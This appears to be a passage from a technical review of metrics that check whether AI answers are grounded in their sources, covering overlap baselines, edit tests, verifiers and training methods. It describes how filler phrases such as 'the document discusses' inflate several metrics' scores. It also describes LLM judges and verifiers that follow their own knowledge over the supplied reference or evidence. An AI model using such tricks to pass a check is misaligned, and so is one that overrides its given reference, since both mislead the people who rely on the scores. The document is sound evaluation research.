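This is the study's best evidence that reliance on density was causing errors, because the two metrics differ in only one respect. Accuracy in the hard group more than doubled, but 59.2% isn't far above guessing, and with 36 pairs it would mean about 21 correct. Durmus and colleagues also don't report an example-level correlation with human scores for the new metric, so it may be better for choosing between systems but no better at filtering single answers.

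Removing too much information about overlap can reduce accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues used a different method to remove most of it from RoBERTa's representation, accuracy fell sharply, most of all on pairs such as non-entailed ones with high overlap. They attribute this to the model's need to combine overlap with other features, such as word order. Adversarial training may also leave unwanted information behind, according to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), so it is worth measuring the finished metric's correlation with density.

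A cruder remedy is to subtract points for overlap. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) scores rewritten sentences by combining entailment with an overlap penalty. The penalty suits this task because the rewritten sentences are meant to add context, which a plain excerpt would not do. In a grounding metric, the same penalty would lower the scores of accurate quotations.

### Overlap baselines in recent papers

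Durmus and colleagues recommended that future studies compare their metrics with simple correlates, but this was still not routine by 2026. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported content, compares eight detectors on question answering, summaries and text written from data. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters does best, scoring above 91 on all three tasks, where guessing would score 50. The comparison includes no overlap measure, so readers can't tell how close a simple count of shared words would have come.

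Other papers include an overlap score but don't compare the answer with its source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares ROUGE-L with an NLI model and seven LLM judges, but it measures overlap with a reference answer. This can make overlap look like a weaker metric than it is. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which using the source document as the reference narrowed the gap between similarity scores and other metrics.

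When papers report a word overlap baseline, it sometimes does surprisingly well. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), ROUGE agreed with human judgments of accuracy better than BERTScore, BARTScore and a metric designed for long documents, but less well than the paper's own metric. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.55 for ROUGE-L on the SummEval data, not far below the 0.65 of the best of 14 metrics. However, it also found that overlap measures failed badly on long documents.

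*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested small detectors on HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. On question answering, ROUGE-L scored 0.817 and an NLI model 0.795, where guessing would give 0.5. On dialogue, the NLI model scored 0.713 and ROUGE-L 0.612. On summaries, the two were almost level at 0.567 and 0.563, but ROUGE-L used the whole document and the NLI model only the first 800 characters. The NLI model's score rose to 0.683 when the researchers split the document into chunks and checked each one.

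ROUGE-L's score of 0.817 comes from counting high overlap as a sign that an answer is false. If high overlap had counted as a sign of truth, as it normally does, ROUGE-L would have scored 0.183. ChatGPT had written the false answers to sound plausible, and they tended to share more wording with the source than the true ones did. Length may be part of the reason. When the source is much longer than the answer, ROUGE-L tends to rise with the answer's length, so false answers that were merely wordier would also have scored higher. A metric that rewarded copying would score well on SummEval but do worse than guessing here.

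## Editing answers to see what moves the score

A third test is to change one thing in an answer, score it again and measure how far the score moves. Unlike a correlation, this gives causal evidence about what affects the score. Under a sound metric, the score rises when the edit removes an error, stays about the same when the edit is a paraphrase, and does not rise when the edit adds source sentences but leaves the error in place.

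### A set of test edits

The drug example can supply a full set of edits. Suppose its source has a second sentence:

*The drug reduced pain in adults but did not reduce pain in children. The trial lasted six weeks.*

Each edit in the first table starts from either the wrong answer, "The drug reduced pain in children", or the right one, "The drug reduced pain in adults". Both have a K-Precision of 1.00 before editing, and the last column gives the value after the edit.

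| Edit | Edited answer | What it tests | Score should | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the wrong answer | The drug reduced pain in adults. | Whether the metric detects the error | Rise | 1.00 |
| Reword the right answer | Adults got pain relief from the medicine. | Whether new wording costs points | Stay high | 0.43 |
| Put the right answer as a double negative | The drug did not fail to reduce pain in adults. | Whether a harmless "not" lowers the score | Stay high | 0.80 |
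| Add a source sentence to the wrong answer | The drug reduced pain in children. The trial lasted six weeks. | Whether copied text can make up for an error | Stay low | 1.00 |
| Add filler to the wrong answer | The drug reduced pain in children. The document discusses. | Whether words without content raise the score | Stay low | 0.78 |
| Add a false conclusion to the right answer | The drug reduced pain in adults, and its effect did not depend on age. | Whether the metric checks more than the main claim | Fall | 0.57 |

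The second table shows edits to the source instead of the answer. The answer is "The drug did not reduce pain in children". The original source supports this answer, which has a K-Precision of 1.00.

| Edit | First sentence of the edited source | What it tests | Score should | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the finding about children | The drug reduced pain in adults. | Whether the score depends on the evidence at all | Fall | 0.50 |
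| Change the second "pain" to "nausea" | The drug reduced pain in adults but did not reduce nausea in children. | Whether related text passes for support | Fall | 1.00 |
| Swap the two groups | The drug reduced pain in children but did not reduce pain in adults. | Whether the metric tracks which group had which result | Fall | 1.00 |
| Write "ibuprofen" for "the drug" in both texts | Ibuprofen reduced pain in adults but did not reduce pain in children. | Whether the metric relies on outside knowledge, since ibuprofen does relieve children's pain | Stay high | 1.00 |

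K-Precision fails several of these tests. In particular, it doesn't move when the source stops supporting the answer but keeps its words.

A real test needs many sources, and it should compare the average gain from corrections with the average absolute change from harmless edits. The absolute value matters because a metric that rises by 0.2 on half the paraphrases and falls by 0.2 on the other half has an average change of zero but is not stable. People should also check the edits. Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to confirm that their rewrites kept the original meaning, but such a model may itself be biased against new wording.

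### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace tested six metrics: the question-based QuestEval, the NLI metric SummaC-Conv, three models trained for evaluation (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge.

Before editing anything, the researchers measured how well surface features alone could predict human labels. They trained a small neural network on six features: shared word pairs, shared names, similarity of sentence vectors, the share of new words, the share of new sentences, and how much shorter the summary was than its source. When the network was reasonably confident, they called an example easy if its label was right and hard if it was wrong. The rest were medium. All six metrics did best on the easy examples and worse on the hard ones. Performance fell sharply for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

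These drops suggest that the metrics use the same surface features as the network, but they don't prove it. Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons, and some of the network's confident "mistakes" may be errors in the human labels.

The edits give more direct evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits that should not affect consistency, such as reordering sentences, paraphrasing, simplifying or using synonyms. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores did not rise meaningfully after the corrections. Some metrics' scores changed more after a harmless rewrite than after a correction. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently scored the corrected summaries higher while keeping its scores fairly stable under the other edits.

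Negation caused trouble even for the better trained models. One summary said the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day. The rewrite said the author "did not realize" it was "not on the day they thought", which means the same. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores after changes like this. When Mujahid and colleagues repeated the test on long documents, they found the same weakness in both. MiniCheck's scores were otherwise very stable there, but AlignScore's dropped substantially when the researchers paraphrased summaries of legal judgments.

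Another edit added the source sentence least related to the summary. It left every error in place, but often raised the scores of SummaC-Conv and the three trained models at least as much as a correction did.

Some increase is reasonable if a metric averages over sentences. Suppose a perfect sentence checker gives 1 to each supported sentence and 0 to the rest, and a summary of n sentences contains one error. Its average is (n − 1)/n. Adding a supported sentence raises the average to n/(n + 1), so

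gain from the added sentence = n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1))

gain from the correction = 1 − (n − 1)/n = 1/n

In a summary of n sentences, correcting the error raises the average n + 1 times as much as adding the copied sentence. For a three-sentence summary, the gains are 0.33 and 0.08. Averaging alone therefore can't explain why adding an irrelevant sentence raised the score as much as a correction did. The metrics must also have given too little credit for fixing the error, or too much for the copied sentence.

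A metric's score can also change when errors are added, but not in proportion to them. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to 100 questions and added errors in four steps. In one answer, they changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from July to August, then to another year, and by the last step had put the colonies under Spanish rule. Metrics that split an answer into claims and check each one tracked the amount of error best. When Llama 3.3 70B split the answers and an NLI model checked the claims, the correlation between the score and the amount of error was −0.83. It was −0.74 when the same Llama model judged the whole answer.

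This doesn't contradict the good result for GPT-4o-mini. Almost by design, a claim-by-claim score falls with each altered fact, but a judge may reasonably give its lowest mark after two serious errors. Gharsallah and colleagues compared answers with a correct answer rather than a source, and did not test harmless rewrites. They recommend using both kinds of edit, because a metric can track errors well and still be easy to fool.

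### Content-free phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to game the metrics. They took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. This led them to the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document.

On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting its errors. The increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

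The examples below are among the most extreme, but they suggest how the inflation works.

| Metric | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase | Average of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The MiniCheck and UniEval scores match the average of the scores for the two parts. The error there came from treating the filler as a well-supported claim. Scoring only sentences that make a claim would help, as would using the lowest sentence score instead of the average. The AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores were well above the average, so the filler may also have changed how these metrics scored the claim.

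Word overlap doesn't explain this result, because the filler can consist mostly of words that aren't in the source. In the drug example, the filler lowers K-Precision to 0.78. A metric can therefore pass every test for copying and still depend on some other surface feature.

### Judges that rely on what they already know

GPT-4o-mini's advantage came with a drawback, because an LLM judge may approve a claim that matches facts from its training data even if the source doesn't support it. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, which contains facts from Wikipedia, false versions of those facts, and articles altered to agree with the false versions. For each fact, the judge scored the true and the false summary against both the original and the altered article.

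With the original article, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. With the altered article, which supports the false summary, it scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases. Such reversals are still rare, but the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed sharply, which makes the two harder to separate with a fixed cut-off.

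Other judges have shown much larger effects in question answering. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one, either chosen at random from answers of the same type or written to be plausible. A judge that followed its instructions would accept answers that matched the new reference and reject the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy on science questions before and after the swap.

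| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning first | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the new reference matched its own answer, so the judges could follow the procedure but failed when the reference conflicted with their own knowledge.

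Prompting didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o. Stronger instructions reduced the drop on randomly swapped science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. GPT-5's small drops suggest that newer models may be much better at this, although grading a short answer is easier than checking claims against a document. The ibuprofen edit is an easy way to test a current judge on that harder task, and is particularly worth running if the sources include fiction, disputed claims or company policies that differ from common practice.

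### Verifiers that ignore part of the evidence

Deleting the evidence tests for the same problem without a false source. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had verifiers decide whether a document supported or refuted a claim and list the sentences they relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A verifier that depended on the evidence would switch to "not enough information". If a₀ is its accuracy at the start and a₁ its accuracy after the first deletion, both measured against the original label, then

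immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

The ideal score is 100%. On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini scored 55%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 75% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%. Keeping the verdict after one deletion isn't always a mistake, because some documents support a claim in several places. But GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its original accuracy even after four deletions. On scientific claims it kept less than 1%, perhaps because it had memorised fewer of them.

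Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 83% to 96% but made it far less sensitive to the evidence, with immediate sensitivity falling to 11%. The training data contained no "not enough information" examples, so fine-tuning never rewarded that label. Adding copies of the documents with the evidence removed raised sensitivity to 99% and kept accuracy at 96%. However, the test deletes evidence in much the same way as the training did, so it may overstate how well the model would recognise other kinds of missing support.

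A verifier can also pass a deletion test while ignoring another text it needs to read. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, studied verifiers that receive a statement about a patient, the patient's radiology report and a cited passage from a reference work. The statement "cardiomegaly is absent" (the heart is not enlarged) needs support from both the report and the passage. Existing tests remove or replace the cited passage but leave the report unchanged.

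Verifiers trained without examples that contradicted the report passed those tests. The researchers then kept the statement and citation the same and swapped the report for another patient's. On the main test set, these verifiers gave the statement a higher score with the right patient's report only 50% to 59% of the time. A verifier that ignored the report would do so 50% of the time. At a cut-off that accepted 90% of supported examples, they accepted an average of 83% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted. Verifiers whose training included contradicted examples accepted 24%.

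LLMs used without extra training had the opposite problem. They usually checked the report, but they accepted 83% of AI-written statements that agreed with the report but whose citation did not support them, compared with 17% for the specially trained verifiers. However, the trained verifiers were often too strict about new evidence, accepting only 14% to 71% of supported examples when the supporting sentences came from reference articles absent from their training data.

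The study also included a simple word-based baseline that was not given the report. It ranked a supported example above an unsupported one 97% of the time, more often than any untrained LLM or publicly available verifier. A method could therefore get a high overall score without using the patient's report. Checking whether a metric uses all of its inputs requires editing each one separately.

### Near misses

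Deleting evidence is only one way to make a claim unsupported. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that benchmarks build their "not enough information" examples in very different ways. Some use a placeholder, such as an empty evidence field, and some use an unrelated passage. Others use a near miss, a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it, like the source about nausea in children.

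Models trained on easy examples of missing evidence don't learn to recognize harder ones. Qiu and colleagues trained three kinds of model on scientific claims, using placeholders where evidence was missing. In all 15 training runs, the models identified "not enough information" perfectly when the test also used placeholders, but never chose that label on near misses.

Two people checked a sample of 250 near misses to confirm that the evidence was insufficient. They found that about 11% were invalid, for example because the evidence did settle the claim. The table shows how one model, DeBERTa, did on 54 checked examples after different kinds of training.

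| "Not enough information" examples in training | Correct | Wrongly labelled "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses found by keyword search | 69% | 14% |
| Related but inconclusive sentences from a cited document | 68% | 7% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% | 57% |
| Sentences from predictable positions | 0% | 91% |

Training on unrelated passages appears to have taught the model to check whether the evidence was on the same topic, a check that copied but unsupported answers would pass easily. Training on a mixture of all the example types, including placeholders, raised accuracy to 92%. With only 54 examples, small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 0% and 69% is far too large to be chance.

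Fine-tuning can cause the same problem in an LLM. Without extra training, Qwen2.5 7B recognised 96% of the near misses, although it chose "not enough information" too often overall. It recognised 1% after fine-tuning on placeholders and 86% after fine-tuning on the mixture. Developers should therefore repeat the near-miss test after fine-tuning a verifier, even if the original model passed.

### Supported parts, unsupported whole

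The facts in a claim can all be right while the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. In the drug example, the source supports "The drug reduced pain in adults", but its two findings together show that the effect did depend on age. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built about 200 such claims each from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. They started from a supported claim, listed the facts behind it and the conclusions that followed from combining them, and corrupted one of those conclusions. People removed claims that were ambiguous or turned out to be supported.

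The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims that four models wrongly accepted. The first number in each cell is for ordinary unsupported claims, which usually change one prominent detail, and the second is for claims with a corrupted conclusion.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 → 11.3 | 7.0 → 9.0 | 7.5 → 12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9 → 15.3 | 8.0 → 17.5 | 15.5 → 26.6 |
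| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4 → 26.1 | 11.0 → 26.0 | 12.7 → 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 → 13.8 | 7.5 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 16.9 |

All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the corrupted conclusions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest if that part is supported. Listing the facts in the prompt did not consistently help, but explaining how they fit together did, so finding the facts wasn't the main difficulty. Stronger models have come out since, so error rates may now be lower.

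A grounding metric that splits an answer into separate facts can miss an error in the conclusion that joins them, because the splitter may drop that conclusion before the checker runs. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to check every part of a claim, it accepted fewer corrupted conclusions but also rejected more supported claims. A test therefore needs to include supported conclusions of the same kind, such as "The drug's effect on pain depended on age". Otherwise, a verifier could seem to improve just by rejecting more claims.

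## When overlap is usable and what happens when it is rewarded

K-Precision fails to detect several of those edits, but real systems may rarely make the errors that the edits imitate. On ordinary answers to factual questions, it has agreed with human judgments of support better than some far more complicated metrics.

### K-Precision on ordinary answers

The evidence comes from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, which gave four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) questions from three collections, together with the Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. Annotators judged whether the passage supported each answer fully, partly or not at all. Dropping the questions whose passage turned out to be irrelevant left 544 answers. The table shows how well several metrics correlated with the human labels when only full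 support counted as a success.

| Metric | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4) | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| Q² | 0.29 |
| LLM judge (GPT-3.5) | 0.24 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.23 |
| FaithCritic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.11 |
| Knowledge F1 | −0.10 |

K-Precision came close to GPT-4, and the comparison may understate its performance. GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, which could in principle correlate perfectly with yes-or-no labels, while a score with many values can't. Since 85.3% of the answers had full support, a score without ties could reach at most √(3 × 0.853 × 0.147) = 0.61. Given that limit, a correlation of 0.50 means that about nine times in ten, K-Precision ranked a fully supported answer above one that wasn't fully supported, with a tie counting as half.

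Precision suits this task because it does not penalise an answer for omitting parts of the passage. F1 does, so it favours long answers. If the passage has 100 words, a three-word answer copied from it has a K-Precision of 1.00 but an F1 of 6/103, or 0.06. A 30-word answer with 24 words from the passage and six invented ones has a K-Precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 48/130, or 0.37. Longer answers have more room for unsupported additions, which probably explains F1's slightly negative correlation. F1 does better when sources are short, as in Wizard of Wikipedia.

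The high share of supported answers also means that only about 80 answers tested whether a metric could detect a failure. About 31 of these had no support at all and generally contained a short invention, which an overlap score can easily detect. For example, when asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, Flan-T5 answered "1835", although according to the passage, pencils had never contained lead.

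The other 49 or so had partial support and tended to follow the passage's wording with small changes. One passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as about 9.9 mph, and GPT-3.5 wrote "10-15 miles per hour". Writing "miles per hour" for "mph" can lower K-Precision more than getting the number wrong. The study doesn't report separate correlations for the two groups, but K-Precision is probably much better at detecting invented content than small changes.

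The researchers then compared the four models by K-Precision. On questions from Google users, Flan-T5 scored 94.0 and GPT-3.5 only 65.5, which they took as a sign that GPT-3.5 was less faithful. But style must account for some of that gap. In a related test on the same questions, 41% of Flan-T5's answers were identical to a short reference answer, compared with 1.4% of GPT-3.5's, which were usually full sentences. The researchers validated K-Precision on single answers, and four models are too few to show whether it ranks systems correctly.

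Overlap also can't score refusals properly. When the researchers supplied an irrelevant passage, the right response was "I don't know", which would have a K-Precision near zero, so they counted refusals instead. K-Precision is most useful when the passage contains the answer, the system mostly keeps to the passage's wording, and its errors are mostly made-up information. Human labels on a sample of responses can show whether a particular system meets these conditions, but a new sample has to be labeled when the system changes.

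### Checking quotations

Exact matching is the right test when the exact wording matters. If an answer puts a sentence in quotation marks, a simple search can check whether it appears in the source. An entailment model would be worse at this because it might accept a good paraphrase. Exact matching is also right for anything a system should reproduce character by character, such as a part number, a web address, a case citation or the definition of a term in a contract.

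In *Evidotes*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check on a browser extension that adds research findings and other patients' stories to health posts on Reddit. A language model writes short claims and attaches quotations from the sources. Of the 621 quotations the researchers could check, 480 (77.3%) matched the source word for word after standard text clean-up. Another 121 had a BERTScore of at least 0.85, which the researchers counted as a faithful paraphrase.

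The looser test helps find the passage that a quotation came from, but it can't show that the quotation is genuine. Removing "not" and a space from a 100-character sentence changes only 4% of its characters. A safer check ignores differences in line breaks, hyphenation and the style of quotation marks, but requires every word and number to match. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the check should find each part in the right order, and someone should read what the ellipsis leaves out. Quotations also need a minimum length or a stated location, since one as short as "in adults" could match almost anywhere in a medical paper.

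Even when the text matches, the source may be quoting someone it disagrees with, or may withdraw the statement in the next sentence. Most importantly, a genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it, as often happened when Claude Opus 5 quoted clinical guidelines.

Bali and colleagues therefore had a doctor judge separately whether claims followed from their quotations. The doctor reviewed all 20 citations that had failed both matching tests and confirmed that nine were invalid inferences. A failed match is a good reason to check a citation more closely, but it doesn't prove that the claim lacks support.

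### Supported answers that don't help

Rewarding support alone can also favour answers that miss the question. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of the early 2023 versions of four search engines that write answers with citations. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and applied the AIS test to its statements and citations.

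In the table, citation precision is the percentage of citations that support their statement, and citation recall is the percentage of statements that their citations fully support. BLEU measures how closely the statements follow the wording of the cited pages.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Helpfulness | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| Perplexity | 72.7 | 68.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
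| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the least helpful answers, while YouChat had the opposite. Across the four systems, citation precision and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both results, because the cited page almost always supports copied text but the text may not answer the query. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which its sources supported but which didn't address the question.

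However, four systems are very few for a correlation. If two scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation this strong in either direction would still occur about 4% of the time. The correlation between copying and citation precision is weaker, at 0.80, and one that strong would occur about 20% of the time. It also depends entirely on Bing Chat, since without it the correlation is −0.41.

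Another problem is that the researchers measured copying only in statements with at least partial support, because they compared each statement with the sentences annotators had picked out as evidence for it. Their measurements therefore can't show whether copied statements were supported more often than reworded ones. Their explanation is plausible, and the Bing Chat example illustrates it well, but the averages are weak evidence for a general trade-off between support and helpfulness. Whether or not there is such a trade-off, a support score needs a separate measure of whether the answer addresses the question.

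### Comparing systems that copy equally

Summarisers tend to make more factual errors as they use more new wording, as *FEQA* (2020) observed, so a higher support score may only mean more copying. To allow for this, *Faithful or Extractive?* compares each system with a control that copies the same amount:

1. Sort the training examples into four equal groups by the coverage of their human-written summaries.
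2. Train the same model, BART, separately on each group. This gives four control models, from one that rewords a lot to one that copies nearly everything.
3. Have people judge whether the source supports each model's summaries.
4. Plot support against coverage and join the four points into a curve.
5. Plot the system of interest on the same graph. If it lies above the curve, it does better than copying alone would explain.

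One of the two collections was Gigaword, where the task is to write a news headline from the article's first sentence. The control models' coverage ranged from 50% to 87%, and the share of "supported" judgments for their headlines rose from 72% to 89%. The table compares four other systems with the curve, estimated by drawing straight lines between neighbouring control models.

| System | Coverage | Judged supported | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
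|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, and DAE-based training ignores words that DAE labels as unsupported. Both beat ordinary BART by at least three points but fall slightly below the curve, so a plain model trained on more extractive examples would have done about as well.

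The Gigaword figures don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that most of the two methods' improvement came from extra copying. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which on this part of the curve would add only about 0.6 points of support, but support rose by 3.8 points. Most of that gain came from closing the gap between ordinary BART and the curve. Perhaps ordinary BART did badly because its training data included many highly reworded headlines that the articles didn't fully support.

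The selector, the researchers' own system, takes a summary from each of the four control models, scores them with a version of FactCC retrained on human labels, and picks the passing summary with the lowest coverage. It copied much less than ordinary BART, and its summaries were slightly better supported. Its lead over the curve is small, and with 200 summaries per system, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points. The selector was also ahead on the other collection, Wikihow, but the paper's tables give inconsistent baseline figures there, apparently because one has its coverage and faithfulness columns swapped.

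A further experiment suggests how much room there is for improvement. When the researchers used the human labels to choose among the four headlines, 98% of the chosen headlines were supported, with a coverage of only 63.6%. This overstates what a real system could do, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the headlines and to score them. Still, for nearly every article, at least one model had written a headline that people accepted, often with plenty of new wording.

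The same comparison could work for systems that answer questions, as long as their training examples vary in how much they copy. The comparison also depends on human labels, because if a copying detector did the scoring, any two systems with the same coverage would get the same score.

### Training a chatbot with control codes

Developers can also use overlap during training. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) does this with the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, in which people often add small talk to information from the source. About 44% of the human replies in the training data are in the first person, and an NLI model classified only 23% as following from the source.

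The researchers labeled the training data instead of throwing most of it away. In front of each example they put three control codes, which recorded whether the human reply used the first person, whether its K-Precision was high, medium or low, and whether the NLI model classified it as entailed. The model learned what replies with each code looked like. When it wrote its own replies, the researchers always gave it the codes for no first person, high K-Precision and entailment.

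With the codes, human ratings of the T5 model's faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5, while relevance fell from 4.84 to 4.66. The researchers also tried drawing up to ten replies until one passed all three checks. Compared with the codes alone, combining the two methods raised relevance to 4.82 but lowered faithfulness to 4.42. Because people did the rating, the gain in faithfulness can't simply be due to a metric that favours a particular style.

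The gain may still have little to do with word overlap, because the human study didn't test the codes separately. Automatic scores suggest that the codes have many of the same effects. The entailment code alone raised T5's average K-Precision from 63.9 to 77.7, slightly more than the K-Precision code did (76.1). Training a system to satisfy an entailment model can therefore make it copy more, even if it isn't told to copy.

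K-Precision had a correlation of 0.83 with the faithfulness ratings, compared with 0.68 for the NLI model. These replies were easy for K-Precision to score because many of the unsupported ones contained personal remarks that shared few words with the source.

Rashkin and colleagues also describe a mistake that the codes didn't prevent. A user asked whether George Foreman had invented the grill he promoted, and the source credited the idea to Michael Boehm. With or without the codes, GPT-2 generated replies stating that Foreman had invented it and then naming Boehm anyway. Answering correctly required inferring from the source that Foreman hadn't invented the grill, not just copying Boehm's name.

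### Training models to copy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy on purpose. They had noticed that, among six models answering the same questions, those that copied more from the source made fewer unsupported statements. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes six answers to a question about a passage. Three are ordinary answers. The others copy heavily: one only reorders sentences from the passage, one adds short links between such sentences, and one is a draft that the model revises until it copies enough.
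2. A program removes answers that do badly on AlignScore, MiniCheck, coverage, density, relevance or fluency. An LLM judge then ranks the rest.
3. If the correct answer is known, the program adds it to the end of the top-ranked answer, and adds wrong answers to the other copy-style ones.
4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the top-ranked answer than the others.

The training needed only 365 questions. The main test was FaithEval, a benchmark with passages that contradict well-known facts, where the right answer is the one in the passage. Three small models trained this way scored 89.3% to 92.8%, 12.2 to 24.5 points above the best competing method.

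In FaithEval, the model answers by choosing one letter from a list of options, so the score doesn't directly reward copied wording. The gain is therefore evidence that training made the models rely more on the passage and less on what they already knew. But a letter contains no claims to check, so the score can't show whether the models' written answers became better supported or just copied more.

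The size of the gain also needs careful interpretation, because 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues tested on the remaining 759 FaithEval questions, but their models had been trained on the same kind of question, while the strongest competitor, Context-DPO, had been trained on a different benchmark, ConFiQA. The 24.5-point figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, and the comparison for that model didn't include Context-DPO. On ConFiQA, which the copying models weren't trained on, the version based on Llama 3 8B scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best other method not trained on it.

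It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the copying. When the researchers left out step 3, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to that of the untrained model, so showing the model which answers were right was essential. Leaving out the copy-style answers also lowered accuracy, which suggests that they helped. Copying alone is not enough. CoCoLex, a competing method that copied almost every word of its responses from the passage, chose the right option on FaithEval 69% of the time with Llama 3 8B, but its written responses contained the right answer only 18% of the time.

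The researchers did evaluate written answers in the first stage, before any training. They used AlignScore and MiniCheck, the same metrics that often rose when Ramprasad and Wallace added an irrelevant source sentence to a summary, so a higher score could come from better support or from the extra copying. The LLM judge is a partial check because it looked for altered facts and for false connections between separate parts of the passage. The table compares ordinary answers, from models told to keep strictly to the passage, with answers made of copied sentences and short linking text. Higher scores are better in every column.

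| Model | Average of AlignScore and MiniCheck: ordinary → linked | Judge's rating: ordinary → linked |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 → 89.3 | 1493 → 1528 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 → 82.0 | 1536 → 1387 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5 → 86.8 | 1502 → 1449 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 → 80.5 | 1477 → 1390 |

For three of the four models, the grounding metrics rose by at least eight points while the judge's rating fell. On the Elo scale used for the ratings, Llama's drop of 150 points means losing about 70% of comparisons. The copied sentences were probably not the problem, because answers that only reordered copied sentences got better ratings than ordinary answers from all four models. The links may have implied connections that the passage didn't make, as "that's why" did in the summary about Mount Everest. The judge could be wrong, but a developer who relied on AlignScore and MiniCheck alone would have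 had no warning that the answers might have become worse.

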